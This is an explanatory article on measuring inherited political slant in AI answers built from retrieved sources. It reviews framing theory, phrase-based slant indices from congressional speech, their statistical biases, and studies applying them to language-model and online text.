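# Measuring inherited framing and partisan vocabulary in AI answers built on retrieved sources

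## What does it mean for an AI answer to inherit the slant of its sources?

AI assistants such as Claude and Gemini often answer by searching the web and writing a reply from the pages they find. On political subjects many of those pages favour one side, sometimes in their claims and sometimes only in their wording and the points they put first. An answer inherits slant when some of that one-sidedness passes into the assistant's own text. Most of the tools for studying this problem come from communication scholars and economists, who worked on framing and slant in newspapers well before language models began to write from sources.

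Suppose a user asks whether the United States should repeal its estate tax, the federal tax on the assets of people who have died. The assistant finds an article whose author calls it the "death tax" throughout and argues that it forces families to sell their farms. The assistant might then write, in its own voice, that repealing the death tax would help families keep their farms. It might instead write that opponents of the tax, who call it the "death tax", expect repeal to help families keep their farms. Or it might drop the article's term but keep the claim, and write that repealing the estate tax would help families keep their farms.

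Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, trace the name "death tax" to conservative opponents of the estate tax. They quote a senior Republican staffer, who said that "estate tax" sounds as if it affects only the wealthy while "death tax" "sounds like it hits everyone", and that the party had trained its members to say "death tax". In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, choosing "death tax" 89 percent of the time. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times, choosing "death tax" 15 percent of the time. That makes "death tax" a partisan phrase, meaning a word or short phrase that one party's politicians use much more often than the other's.

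By the same counts, "estate tax" is also a partisan phrase, used more by Democrats, although it is the tax's ordinary legal name. An assistant that replaces "death tax" with "estate tax" is therefore not clearly using a neutral term. It has also repeated the claim about farms without saying that an opponent of the tax made it. The attributed answer still contains "death tax", so a count of partisan phrases would treat it the same as the answer that adopts the term, but only the attributed answer tells the reader whose term and argument it is.

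### How documents reach the answer

Such answers rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and a language model answers with those documents in its input. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The paper's system joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, which the paper described as combining two memories, the knowledge the model acquired in training and holds in its weights, and the collection of documents. Commercial assistants now search the open web, but the division still matters here because the words of an answer can come from either memory.

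According to *Web search tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. It might or might not search for the estate-tax question, since a pending bill is news but the main arguments are old. Without a search, the answer has no retrieved document to inherit slant from, so any slant comes from the model's training or the user's phrasing.

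If the model does search, it writes one or more queries, as Google describes for Gemini, and these need not repeat the user's words. *Masking or Mitigating?*, a 2026 study of the retrieval step, notes that production systems routinely rewrite queries with a language model or have the model draft an imagined document to search with. Slant can enter at this point, because a query for "death tax repeal" is likely to bring back more pages by people who use that name than a query for "estate tax repeal" would.

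Many systems then match by meaning as well as by keyword. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) gives the example of a question about the causes of climate change. The software turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the documents with the most similar vectors.

A search usually returns more text than the answer needs, so the system selects what to use. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, describe ranking by topical relevance, recency and source credibility. Newer versions of Claude's search tool also let the model write and run code that filters the results before they reach its input, and developers can limit a search to certain web domains or block others. A developer who allowed only the sites of groups campaigning for repeal would determine much of the slant before any user asked a question.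 *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that a misranked passage can bias the written answer irreversibly. That word fits a system that searches once, but it is too strong for an assistant that, like Claude, can search again within the same turn.

The system next places the remaining pages and snippets in the model's input, a step that Google calls context injection in its guide for building AI agents. The model then produces its reply from text that includes "death tax". It can keep the term, attribute it or replace it, and it also determines which argument comes first and which is left out. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and De Souza (2026) allow for a system to transmit, amplify or suppress the ideological content of its documents.

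Google's citations mark where each cited passage of an answer begins and ends and link it to a web address. Anthropic's include up to 150 characters of the cited page. Neither format records whether a contested term came from the source or the model. A conventional results page shows each outlet's headline beside its name, whereas a synthesized answer combines several outlets in one voice.

### Slant and frame

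From here on, slant means the degree to which a text's wording, emphasis or selection resembles that of one political side. This definition follows Gentzkow and Shapiro, who compared the language of newspapers with that of congressional Republicans and Democrats (the next section explains the calculation). Because the definition concerns only resemblance, a phrase such as "death tax" counts towards slant even if the writer used it from habit, with no wish to persuade, and even if the reader is not moved by it. Resemblance also does not supply a neutral point, and Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index can compare newspapers with one another but not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting.

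A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent and so suggests a particular reading of it. The standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), describes two operations, selection and salience. A writer selects certain features of a situation and makes them salient, meaning easier for an audience to notice, find meaning in or remember. Writers can make information more salient by where they place it, by repeating it, or by tying it to familiar cultural symbols.

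In Entman's account, the selected aspects promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. The author of the article in the estate-tax case could define the problem as families losing their farms when an owner dies, blame the tax, judge it unfair to tax people at death, and propose repeal. An author on the other side might define the problem as the concentration of inherited wealth, blame exemptions that let fortunes pass untaxed, judge it unfair that heirs receive so much they did not earn, and propose a higher tax. Entman adds that one sentence may perform several of these functions, that many sentences perform none, and that a frame need not include all four.

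The signs of a frame include keywords, stock phrases, the choice of sources, sentences that reinforce one another, and omissions. Entman's example of omission is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which the news presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions with war likely later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as a remedy. An assistant can therefore delete every "death tax" and still keep the article's frame, if the answer opens with the family farm and never mentions who inherits the largest estates.

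*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes frames in communication, found in what a speaker says, from frames in thought, found in how a person understands a situation. Inherited slant concerns frames in communication. Whether an inherited frame changes a reader's mind is a separate question, and Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience.

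Druckman also distinguishes two kinds of framing effect, and the difference matters throughout measurement. Equivalence framing (Druckman writes "equivalency") presents the same information in different but logically equivalent words. For example, 5 percent unemployment is 95 percent employment, and a programme that saves 200 of 600 people is one under which 400 die. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, as when a politician presents spending on the poor either as a way for people to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they are not logically equivalent.

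An editor can undo equivalence framing by changing words without changing any claim, meaning any statement that could be true or false. Undoing emphasis framing means adding, removing or reordering claims. "Death tax" and "estate tax" name the same tax, so any sentence that is true with one name is true with the other. But the staffer whom Gentzkow and Shapiro quote valued "death tax" for suggesting that everyone pays, which is itself a claim that a reader could check. Under Druckman's condition, two wordings belong under equivalence only if one can clearly establish that they are objectively or logically equivalent, and political vocabulary will often fail that test in borderline cases.

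### Four things that are easily confused

When an assistant retrieves an article that repeatedly uses the phrase "death tax" and then writes "death tax" in its answer, it may have inherited the phrase from the article. The user may also have used the phrase in the question, or the model may tend to use it regardless of what it retrieves. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, list training data, retrieved documents and user queries as separate sources of bias in these systems.

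An answer has inherited slant if the same model, asked the same question, would have shown no slant or a different slant had the retrieved documents used other words or another frame. If the assistant would have written "death tax" even from an article that said "estate tax" throughout, it did not inherit the term, however closely its answer matches the article it retrieved. An answer with no partisan phrases has still inherited the article's framing if it begins with farms only because the article did.

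The model can also add slant that the documents do not have, which is called introduced slant. One way this happens is through house vocabulary, the words a model prefers regardless of its sources. A model that always writes "estate tax" will use a phrase that Democrats favoured even when every retrieved page avoids it. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from news summaries. A human summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Because this comparison is between two summaries, it shows that their framing differs but not whether the model introduced the word "scandal" or inherited it from the article.

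Slant from the choice of documents arises earlier. Suppose the search returns five articles for repeal and none against. A model that summarizes all five fairly will produce a one-sided answer, and rewording the answer or the articles would not supply the missing arguments. Fixing this requires changing the query, the ranking or the list of permitted sites. In practice, this slant overlaps with inherited slant, because the choice of documents determines which wording and frames the model can adopt. But even five neutral reports can be a slanted selection if all of them cover the hardships of farmers.

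Stance is the position an answer takes on the issue, such as repealing the tax or keeping it. Triedman and Shmatikov study stance on questions of opinion with two possible responses. They record which side a model takes with no arguments in its input, then supply arguments to see whether the side changes. Such a change need not involve slanted language, because a model could move towards repeal after receiving a dry list of economic arguments and still write "estate tax" throughout. An assistant can also use slanted language without taking a stance, for example by calling the tax a "death tax" in every paragraph while declining to recommend anything. Triedman and Shmatikov call a model's tendency to change sides in response to arguments "open-mindedness", and they decline to say whether more or less of it is better.

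### Why an accurate, cited answer can still be slanted

An accuracy check tests whether each claim in an answer is true, and a citation check tests whether the linked page supports the claim. A slanted answer can pass both, because the slant may lie in what things are called, the order of the claims or the claims left out. Pastorino and Moosavi make this point about summaries, which are usually tested for factuality, coherence and coverage, with little attention to which interpretation the selected details favour.

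Users also sometimes want an answer to inherit its source's slant. Someone who asks what an article argues should get its argument, and probably its vocabulary, since an assistant that changed "death tax" to "estate tax" without saying so would misreport how the author made the case. Inheritance becomes a problem when the user asks about the tax itself and the assistant presents one side's description as its own.

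Entman saw the same difficulty in journalism, where reporters can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a dominant frame that keeps most readers from a balanced assessment. He distinguishes between including scattered opposing facts and challenging the frame. An assistant that ends three paragraphs on family farms with a sentence noting that supporters of the tax disagree has only included an opposing fact. To challenge the frame, it would have to set out the supporters' own account of the problem, its cause and its remedy, and make that account as easy to notice as the one about farms.

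## How does a phrase-based index turn word choice into a slant score?

A phrase-based slant index places a text between two parties by how often it uses each side's partisan phrases. Gentzkow and Shapiro built the best-known index to compare American newspapers. They began with politicians because a member of Congress has a known party, whereas people disagree about where a newspaper stands.

### From speeches to a score

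Gentzkow and Shapiro downloaded the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debate in both chambers, and used software to identify the speaker of each passage. They dropped procedural speech, block quotations and documents members had inserted, so the counts would reflect members' own words. They then removed very common words such as "to" and "the" and reduced the rest to their stems, so "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became "war terror" and counted as one phrase. They counted how often each speaker and each party used every two-word and three-word phrase.

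Members of Congress used millions of different phrases, too many to search for in newspaper archives. To shorten the list, the two economists first removed phrases that newspapers print very rarely or very often. They kept a two-word phrase only if it had appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines between 2000 and 2005, and a three-word phrase only if it had appeared in 5 to 1,000. They also dropped any phrase that occurred in the full text of more than 400,000 documents. These limits removed "yield the remainder of my time", which is common in Congress but rare in newspapers, and "exchange rate", which is too common to reveal anyone's politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro call the cutoffs arbitrary and report that tighter ones did not change their results.

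They ranked the remaining phrases by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far two groups' counts depart from what one would expect if the groups behaved alike. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and R′ and D′ the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. Then:

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

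If the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech, R·D′ equals D·R′ and the statistic is zero. It grows as the shares move apart and as the number of uses increases. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would rank highest the phrases that one Republican had said once and no Democrat had said, which often happens by chance. The textbook formula also multiplies by the total number of phrases, but that total is the same for every phrase of a given length, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 highest-ranking phrases of each length, 1,000 in all.

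The phrases that Democrats used more included "private accounts", "tax breaks", "minimum wage", "oil companies" and "war in Iraq". The Republican ones included "death tax", "tax relief", "personal accounts", "illegal aliens" and "war on terror". Some of these are rival names for the same thing, which party strategists promoted. A 2005 memo by the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts", never "private accounts", when discussing President Bush's plan for Social Security. Other phrases only name subjects that one party discussed more that year. "Rosa Parks" is on the Democratic list, and "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" are on the Republican one. An AI answer about heating bills would therefore contain a Republican phrase if it mentioned natural gas.

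Each phrase then needs a weight. As a measure of each member's ideology, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the share of the two-party vote that George W. Bush won in the member's state or district in 2004. For each phrase they fitted a straight line across all members:

f = a + b·y

Here y is Bush's vote share, a is the intercept, b is the slope, and f is the phrase's relative frequency, meaning the member's uses of that phrase divided by the member's uses of all 1,000 phrases. A positive slope means members from more Republican constituencies used the phrase more. A phrase with a slope of zero has no effect on the score.

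To score a newspaper, they calculated the same relative frequencies for its news coverage and looked for the value of y that best fitted them, given the lines from Congress. Least squares, the usual method of fitting, gives:

score = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Both sums run over all 1,000 phrases. The score is on the same scale as a vote share, so a newspaper that scores 0.55 uses the phrases in roughly the same way as a member of Congress whose constituency gave Bush 55 percent of the vote.

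Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, showed that the index is effectively a sum of phrase frequencies, each weighted by its correlation with the members' partisanship. This is equivalent to the simplest form of partial least squares, a general method for predicting one quantity from many related ones. Taddy also pointed out that party had already influenced which phrases were chosen, before any weighting.

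In the main test of the index, Gentzkow and Shapiro scored the members of Congress themselves and found a correlation of 0.61 between the scores and the members' actual ideology (1 would be a perfect match). Squaring 0.61 gives 0.37, so ideology accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in scores and the rest is noise. They conclude that if the same holds for newspapers, about 63 percent of the variation in newspapers' scores is noise. The true share may be higher, because they used the same members to choose the phrases, set the weights and test the index.

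Newspapers have no known true ideology to check the index against, so the study used reader ratings from Mondo Times, a website where users place newspapers between liberal and conservative. Among papers with at least two ratings and 25,000 uses of the phrases, the correlation was 0.40. A perfect match was not expected, since most papers had few ratings and users were judging opinion pages as well as news. Word choice at individual papers also fits their politics. In 2005 the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the ratio at the more conservative *Washington Times* was 1.3. With 433 newspapers in the sample, an index this noisy can still reveal general patterns, such as a link between a paper's slant and its readers' politics, but it is a much weaker guide to any one newspaper.

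### A worked score for a short answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index has only two phrases. "Death tax" has an intercept of −0.2 and a slope of 1.2, and "estate tax" has an intercept of 1.2 and a slope of −1.2. By these lines, a member from an evenly divided district says "death tax" 40 percent of the time, and a member from a district where Bush won 75 percent of the vote says it 70 percent of the time. The negative intercept is the line's value for a district without any Bush voters and has no meaning of its own.

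An assistant now writes an answer that uses "death tax" twice and "estate tax" six times.

| Phrase | Uses | f | a | b | b(f − a) | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | 2 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.44 |
| "estate tax" | 6 | 0.75 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.54 | 1.44 |
| Sum | 8 | 1.00 | | | 1.08 | 2.88 |

The score is 1.08 divided by 2.88, or 0.375. If the assistant writes "death tax" once more, the relative frequencies become one third and two thirds, and the score rises to 0.444, a change of 7 percentage points of vote share. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used the study's phrases more than 13,000 times in a year. In a text with that many uses in the same proportions, one more "death tax" would raise this two-phrase score by about 0.00005.

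Chance also has a large effect on the score. Suppose a model picks "death tax" one time in four whenever it names the tax. Over many answers with eight mentions each, the average score would be 0.375. But about one answer in ten would not contain "death tax" at all and would score 0.167, and about one in nine would contain it at least four times and would score 0.583 or more. A researcher who scored a single answer could therefore place the same model on either side of the middle. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.13, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,300 mentions. Even that figure is too low, because it treats every mention as a separate choice, and writers tend to settle on one name and repeat it.

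Pooling many answers helps, but they need to cover many questions. Any one of the 1,000 phrases usually makes up a small part of the total in a year of speeches, while two or three can make up all of it in an answer about one subject. Similarly, a large share of the matches in the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, came from "African American", a phrase that strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress. This put the newspaper's score more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out of their analysis. An answer that contains none of the phrases has no score, because calculating its relative frequencies would mean dividing by zero.

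### How differently do two groups speak?

The index scores a single text. A researcher may instead want to know how much wording differs overall between two sets of texts, such as answers written from conservative articles and answers written from liberal ones. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) studies this problem using speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016.

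They measure partisanship by how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. The listener knows how often each party uses every phrase, and starts out thinking that the speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat. Let p be the share of Republican speech that a phrase makes up, and q its share of Democratic speech. On hearing the phrase, the listener puts the probability that the speaker is a Republican at ρ = p/(p + q). Partisanship is the probability that the listener will, on average, give to the speaker's true party:

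π = ½ Σ p·ρ + ½ Σ q·(1 − ρ)

The sums run over all phrases. A value of 0.5 means the parties use every phrase at the same rate, and a value of 1 means they have no phrases in common. If members could say only "death tax" or "estate tax", the counts from 2005 would give a value of 0.77. Over the whole vocabulary, one phrase is much weaker evidence of a speaker's party, because both parties use most phrases at similar rates.

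The plug-in estimate of partisanship, which puts the observed frequencies straight into the formula, can be too high when many phrases are rare. It works well for two phrases that members said hundreds of times, but Gentzkow and colleagues had 508,352 different phrases, and in any one session of Congress members said 99 percent of them fewer than 200 times. If members say a phrase only once in a session, only one party can have said it, so the plug-in estimate of ρ is exactly 0 or 1, even if the speaker's party had nothing to do with the choice. As an invented extreme, suppose a Republican and a Democrat each draw ten phrases at random from the same list of a million. They will almost certainly have none in common, so the plug-in estimate will be 1, although the true value is 0.5.

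The estimate is too high because the same sample enters the formula twice. If Republicans happen to say "natural gas" a few more times than usual, the sample overstates both how often Republicans use the phrase and how strongly it indicates that a speaker is Republican. The formula multiplies these two quantities, which compounds the error. This error, called finite-sample bias, shrinks as the amount of speech grows.

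To see how large the bias was, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties to speakers at random and repeated the calculation. Partisanship in this shuffled data is 0.5 by construction, but the plug-in estimates were far higher. They also rose and fell over the decades much as the estimates from the real data did, so most of the apparent history was bias. A significant bias remained even after the rarest 99 percent of phrases were discarded. An index that Jensen and colleagues published in 2012 had shown language in Congress to be as polarized in the distant past as in recent years. It behaved the same way when Gentzkow and colleagues shuffled its party labels.

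One of their two corrections is a leave-out estimator. For each speaker, it takes the phrase frequencies from that speaker's own words and the values of ρ from everyone else's, so one person's chance overuse of a phrase no longer affects the estimate of how partisan that phrase is. On the shuffled data, this estimator stays close to 0.5 throughout. *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019) applies it to tweets about 21 mass shootings and also uses each user's value to measure how polarized that user's language is.

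The leave-out estimator cannot control for differences between speakers other than party. For example, Republicans and Democrats tend to come from different parts of the country, and the measure is not supposed to capture regional habits of speech. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore prefer a penalized estimator. It fits a model in which each phrase has a coefficient for party, with controls for the speaker's state, region, gender and chamber and for whether the party holds the majority. It penalizes every nonzero party coefficient, so a phrase counts as partisan only if the evidence outweighs the penalty. This probably makes the estimates slightly too low, whereas the leave-out estimates are slightly too high.

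Gentzkow and colleagues express partisanship as the chance of guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 phrases once common words are removed. With the correction, that chance was 54 percent in 1873–75, only 57 percent in 1989–90, and 73 percent by 2007–09. Without the correction, partisanship appears to be no higher today than in the past. *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2022) reports the same pattern from a model that learns without party labels, with no noteworthy partisanship before the 1990s.

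Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same topic, rather than discussing different topics. Gentzkow and colleagues found this by sorting phrases into 22 topics, such as taxes and immigration, and measuring partisanship within and between them. They cannot say for certain why the increase began when it did, but the turning point coincides with the 1994 election, when Luntz and other Republican strategists used focus groups to find effective language and spread it among candidates.

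The same bias can affect comparisons of AI answers. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers written from conservative articles and 100 written from liberal ones, counts every two-word phrase and puts the frequencies into the formula. The result will exceed 0.5 even if the articles had no effect on the model's wording. Shuffling the labels and recalculating shows how much of the excess is due to chance. An index with weights from Congress avoids this bias because its weights don't depend on the answers, but its scores for short answers are still noisy.

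### Which words make the difference?

Sometimes a researcher needs a list of the words that separate two sets of texts, not just a single number for the overall difference. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) used US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000 to compare ways of making such lists.

Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's gives common words too much weight. This method ranked "to" as the most Democratic word in the speeches and "the" as the most Republican. Many researchers would delete such words in advance, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did. Monroe and colleagues object that this also deletes "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion.

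Another option is the log-odds ratio. A party's odds for a word are its uses of that word divided by its uses of all other words, and the log-odds ratio is the logarithm of one party's odds divided by the other's. It has the opposite fault, because its most extreme values belong to rare words. In the abortion speeches, "bankruptcy" was hardly central to the debate, but it ranked among the most Democratic words because the Democratic senator Charles Schumer had proposed to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines.

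Monroe and colleagues keep the log-odds ratio and divide it by a measure of its own uncertainty. Let r and d be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a word, and m and n the total number of words each party spoke. The method adds to each count a prior, written α, which is a number of imaginary uses. The sum of α over all words is α₀. Then:

δ = log[(r + α) / (m + α₀ − r − α)] − log[(d + α) / (n + α₀ − d − α)]

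variance of δ ≈ 1/(r + α) + 1/(d + α)

z = δ / √variance

A positive z marks a Republican word and a negative z a Democratic one, and a value further from zero means stronger evidence. Suppose one set of answers uses "death tax" 3 times in 10,000 words and another uses it once in 10,000. Ignoring the prior, δ is about 1.1 and z is about 0.95, well short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the counts were 300 and 100 in a million words each, δ would be the same but z would be about 9.5.

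The choice of prior also affects which words look partisan. Monroe and colleagues set α in proportion to how common each word is in Senate speech on all topics. A frequent word such as "the" then starts with a large number of imaginary uses for both parties, so it takes a lot of evidence to make it look partisan. With this prior, "the", "of" and "be" dropped out of the top 20 Republican words, and "infant", "brutal" and "alive" were among their replacements. Their illustrations use speech on one topic at a time, because pooling all topics would mix differences in wording with differences in subject.

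Ranking words by chi-squared, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did, selects nearly the same words as ranking them by z when the prior is weak. But chi-squared does not show which party favours a word, and its value has no clear meaning as a weight. Gentzkow and Shapiro get the direction and the weight from their regressions, which require an ideology score for every speaker. Weighted log-odds needs only two sets of text and a background collection for the prior, and a researcher can calculate it without fitting a model. That makes it the better choice for finding which words differ between two sets of AI answers, especially when the sets are small and deal with the same question. However, it does not score individual answers, and because it pools all the text in each set, one long answer that repeats a phrase can make the phrase look typical of the whole set.

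To produce a short list of partisan words, Monroe and colleagues offer a variant with a different prior that sets most words' partisan differences to exactly zero. With it, they found almost no partisan words in speeches congratulating sports teams from senators' home states. In speeches on taxes, they found familiar ones, including "death" for Republicans and "estate" for Democrats. They then searched news from 1999 and 2000 for the word "tax" together with four words from each side. The odds of a Democratic word over a Republican one were about 20 percent higher in the *New York Times* than in the *Washington Times*, and about 63 percent higher on National Public Radio than on Fox News.

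### What the indices assume

In their original applications to American politics, all of these methods place language between two parties. Gentzkow and colleagues excluded every speaker who was neither a Republican nor a Democrat. The Gentzkow–Shapiro formula can still score a libertarian or socialist text, but the score depends only on which Republican and Democratic phrases the text contains. A text that uses phrases from both sides equally can score the same as one that uses mild language throughout. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) cites work that applied the penalized estimator outside the United States, to the manifestos of French parliamentary candidates, but that work still placed them on a single line from left to right.

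The methods also need texts from speakers whose side the researcher already knows, and the researcher then applies the resulting index to other writers. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that a newspaper's departures from the congressional pattern are unrelated to the phrases' slopes. The *Chicago Defender* did not fit that assumption, because a newspaper for Black readers has reasons to write "African American" that have little to do with Democratic speeches. Quotation causes a similar difficulty. In an audit of newspaper articles, 36 percent of the uses of "death tax" were in quotation marks, and a later section discusses removing them. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, point out that such measures can show the direction and size of a partisan difference, but not whether it comes from supporting one side or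 from criticizing the other.

Finally, the phrases have to keep their political meaning. Gentzkow and colleagues found that "tax relief" and "minimum wage" shifted between the parties before each became strongly associated with one. "American people" was among the ten most Democratic phrases in Congress in 2007–08 and among the ten most Republican in 2015–16. A word's association can also change within a few years. Monroe and colleagues found that "Iraq" became a Republican word in defence debates after the attacks of September 2001, then moved towards the Democrats as the war went badly.

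An index from 2005 is a doubtful guide to slant in an AI answer written in 2026, because it includes phrases about Bush's plan for Social Security and his judicial nominees but contains none of the partisan phrases that came into use later. *Media Slant is Contagious* accounts for such changes by fitting its model separately for each period it studies. But a shorter period contains less speech, so more phrases will look partisan by chance, and correcting for finite-sample bias becomes more important.

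## Do these slant scores stay valid on text written by AI?

Researchers who score AI answers with phrases from congressional speeches assume that words that distinguish the parties there also indicate slant in a chatbot's reply. Rozado (2025) relied on this assumption to compare 28 language models in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, and supported it with a check on news articles. A test on television transcripts gave a much worse result.

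### Congressional phrases applied to model text

Rozado took speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022 and ranked their two-word phrases by the chi-squared statistic that Gentzkow and Shapiro had used. To remove congressional jargon, he deleted words such as "tempore" and "yielded" and kept only phrases that were also fairly common in the *New York Times*. He then took the 1,000 most partisan phrases from each side. The Democratic phrases include "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican phrases include "southern border", "government spending" and "balanced budget".

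Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, 5,160 texts in all. Rozado pooled each model's texts and calculated the share of its partisan phrases that each phrase made up. He compared these shares with each party's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

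Here p and q are a phrase's shares in the two bodies of text, and the sums run over all the phrases. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no phrases in common. It equals the average information, in bits, that one phrase gives about which of the two texts it came from. Rozado's score is a model's divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its wording is closer to the Democrats'. If the list held only "death tax" and "estate tax", with the counts from Congress in 2005, a model that used "death tax" a quarter of the time would diverge from the Democrats by 0.01 and from the Republicans by 0.33, for a score of −0.32.

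All 20 conversational models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored closer to the Democrats. Six base models, which have no training in following instructions, leaned the same way but less. Rozado also included two models fine-tuned on politically skewed text. LeftwingGPT used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT favoured Republican phrases only slightly. None of the models had source documents to write from, so the scores measure the models' own vocabulary rather than slant inherited from sources.

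The finite-sample bias described in the previous section affects this measure too. But Rozado compared the same output with both parties, so much of the bias should cancel in the subtraction, and with thousands of texts per model it is probably small. The bias would matter more in a study that scored a few dozen answers.

Topic choice is a bigger problem, because a model that has to recommend a policy on voting rights will write "voting rights", a Democratic phrase, whatever it recommends. Every model had the same topics, so the topics cannot explain the gap between LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, but they could move all the scores towards the Democrats. Rozado also suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps", which would explain RightwingGPT's weak result. He calls this speculative,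 since nobody has a definitive sample of everyday language to check it against.

To validate the phrases, Rozado scored a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, a company that places outlets on a scale from left to right. This is good evidence that the phrases can rank outlets, but it does not show where the neutral point lies, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the finding that every conversational model leans left. Rozado also pooled each outlet's articles by year. Each score rests on roughly 3,000 articles, so the check does not show that the phrases can score a single answer.

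### Scoring one short text at a time

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, applied the method to much shorter texts. They used phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record to score 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. The scale runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), with 0 as neutral.

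The comments averaged 34 words. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the scores were all zero, so at least half of the comments scored zero, most likely because they contained none of the phrases. The Gentzkow–Shapiro formula gives such a comment no score, but here it counts as neutral, the same as a comment that balances the two sides.

Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers and described the results as broadly consistent. All seven associations were positive and statistically significant, but with nearly seven million texts, even a negligible association is significant. None explained as much as 0.1 percent of the variation, a correlation of about 0.03 at best. A comment's phrase score therefore predicts almost nothing about its classifier scores, and the comparison does not show which is wrong.

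This noise may also affect the study's main finding, that liberal-leaning authors became more liberal and conservative-leaning authors more conservative after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Wang and colleagues sorted authors by the slant of their comments from June to November 2021, then used the last three of those months as the "before" period of their comparison year. When people are grouped by a noisy score, some land in a group by chance, and their later scores drift back towards the middle. In the comparison year, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0029 to the right and conservative-leaning authors 0.0029 to the left. In the year of ChatGPT's release, the two groups moved by only 0.0001 and 0.0003, both to the left. Nearly all of the reported effect therefore comes from the drift towards the middle in the comparison year. The study's checks for the midterm elections and for wider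 trends on Reddit address other explanations.

Wang and colleagues also found that AI-assisted replies moved towards the position of the post they answered, which would resemble an assistant taking on the slant of its input. That comparison uses a later baseline, so the sorting problem does not affect it in the same way. However, it depends on a detector, with the 30 percent of comments rated least human counted as AI-assisted.

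### The television test

The television study by Dutta and colleagues tested congressional phrases against human ratings of individual texts. From speeches given in 2015 and 2016, they selected the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases that also appeared at least 20 times in their television transcripts. They then fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of uninformative phrases, to predict each legislator's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology based on votes in Congress. The model did well on held-out congressional data, with a correlation of 0.849 and an R² of 0.678, meaning it explained about 68 percent of the variation.

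Three trained research assistants then rated 250 segments of television news, each about 800 words long, on an 11-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The model's scores had a correlation of only 0.225 with these ratings, so they explained about 5 percent of the variation. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.34, so sampling error cannot explain the drop. The correlation was 0.119 on segments that other researchers had labelled for an earlier study.

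As an alternative, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score each segment from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with the research assistants' ratings and at about 0.80 with the earlier study's labels. The first figure is somewhat inflated because Dutta and colleagues chose the 250 segments to spread across the range of GPT-4o's own scores, and a high correlation is easier to reach in a sample with many strongly slanted texts. The congressional model had the same advantage but still did badly.

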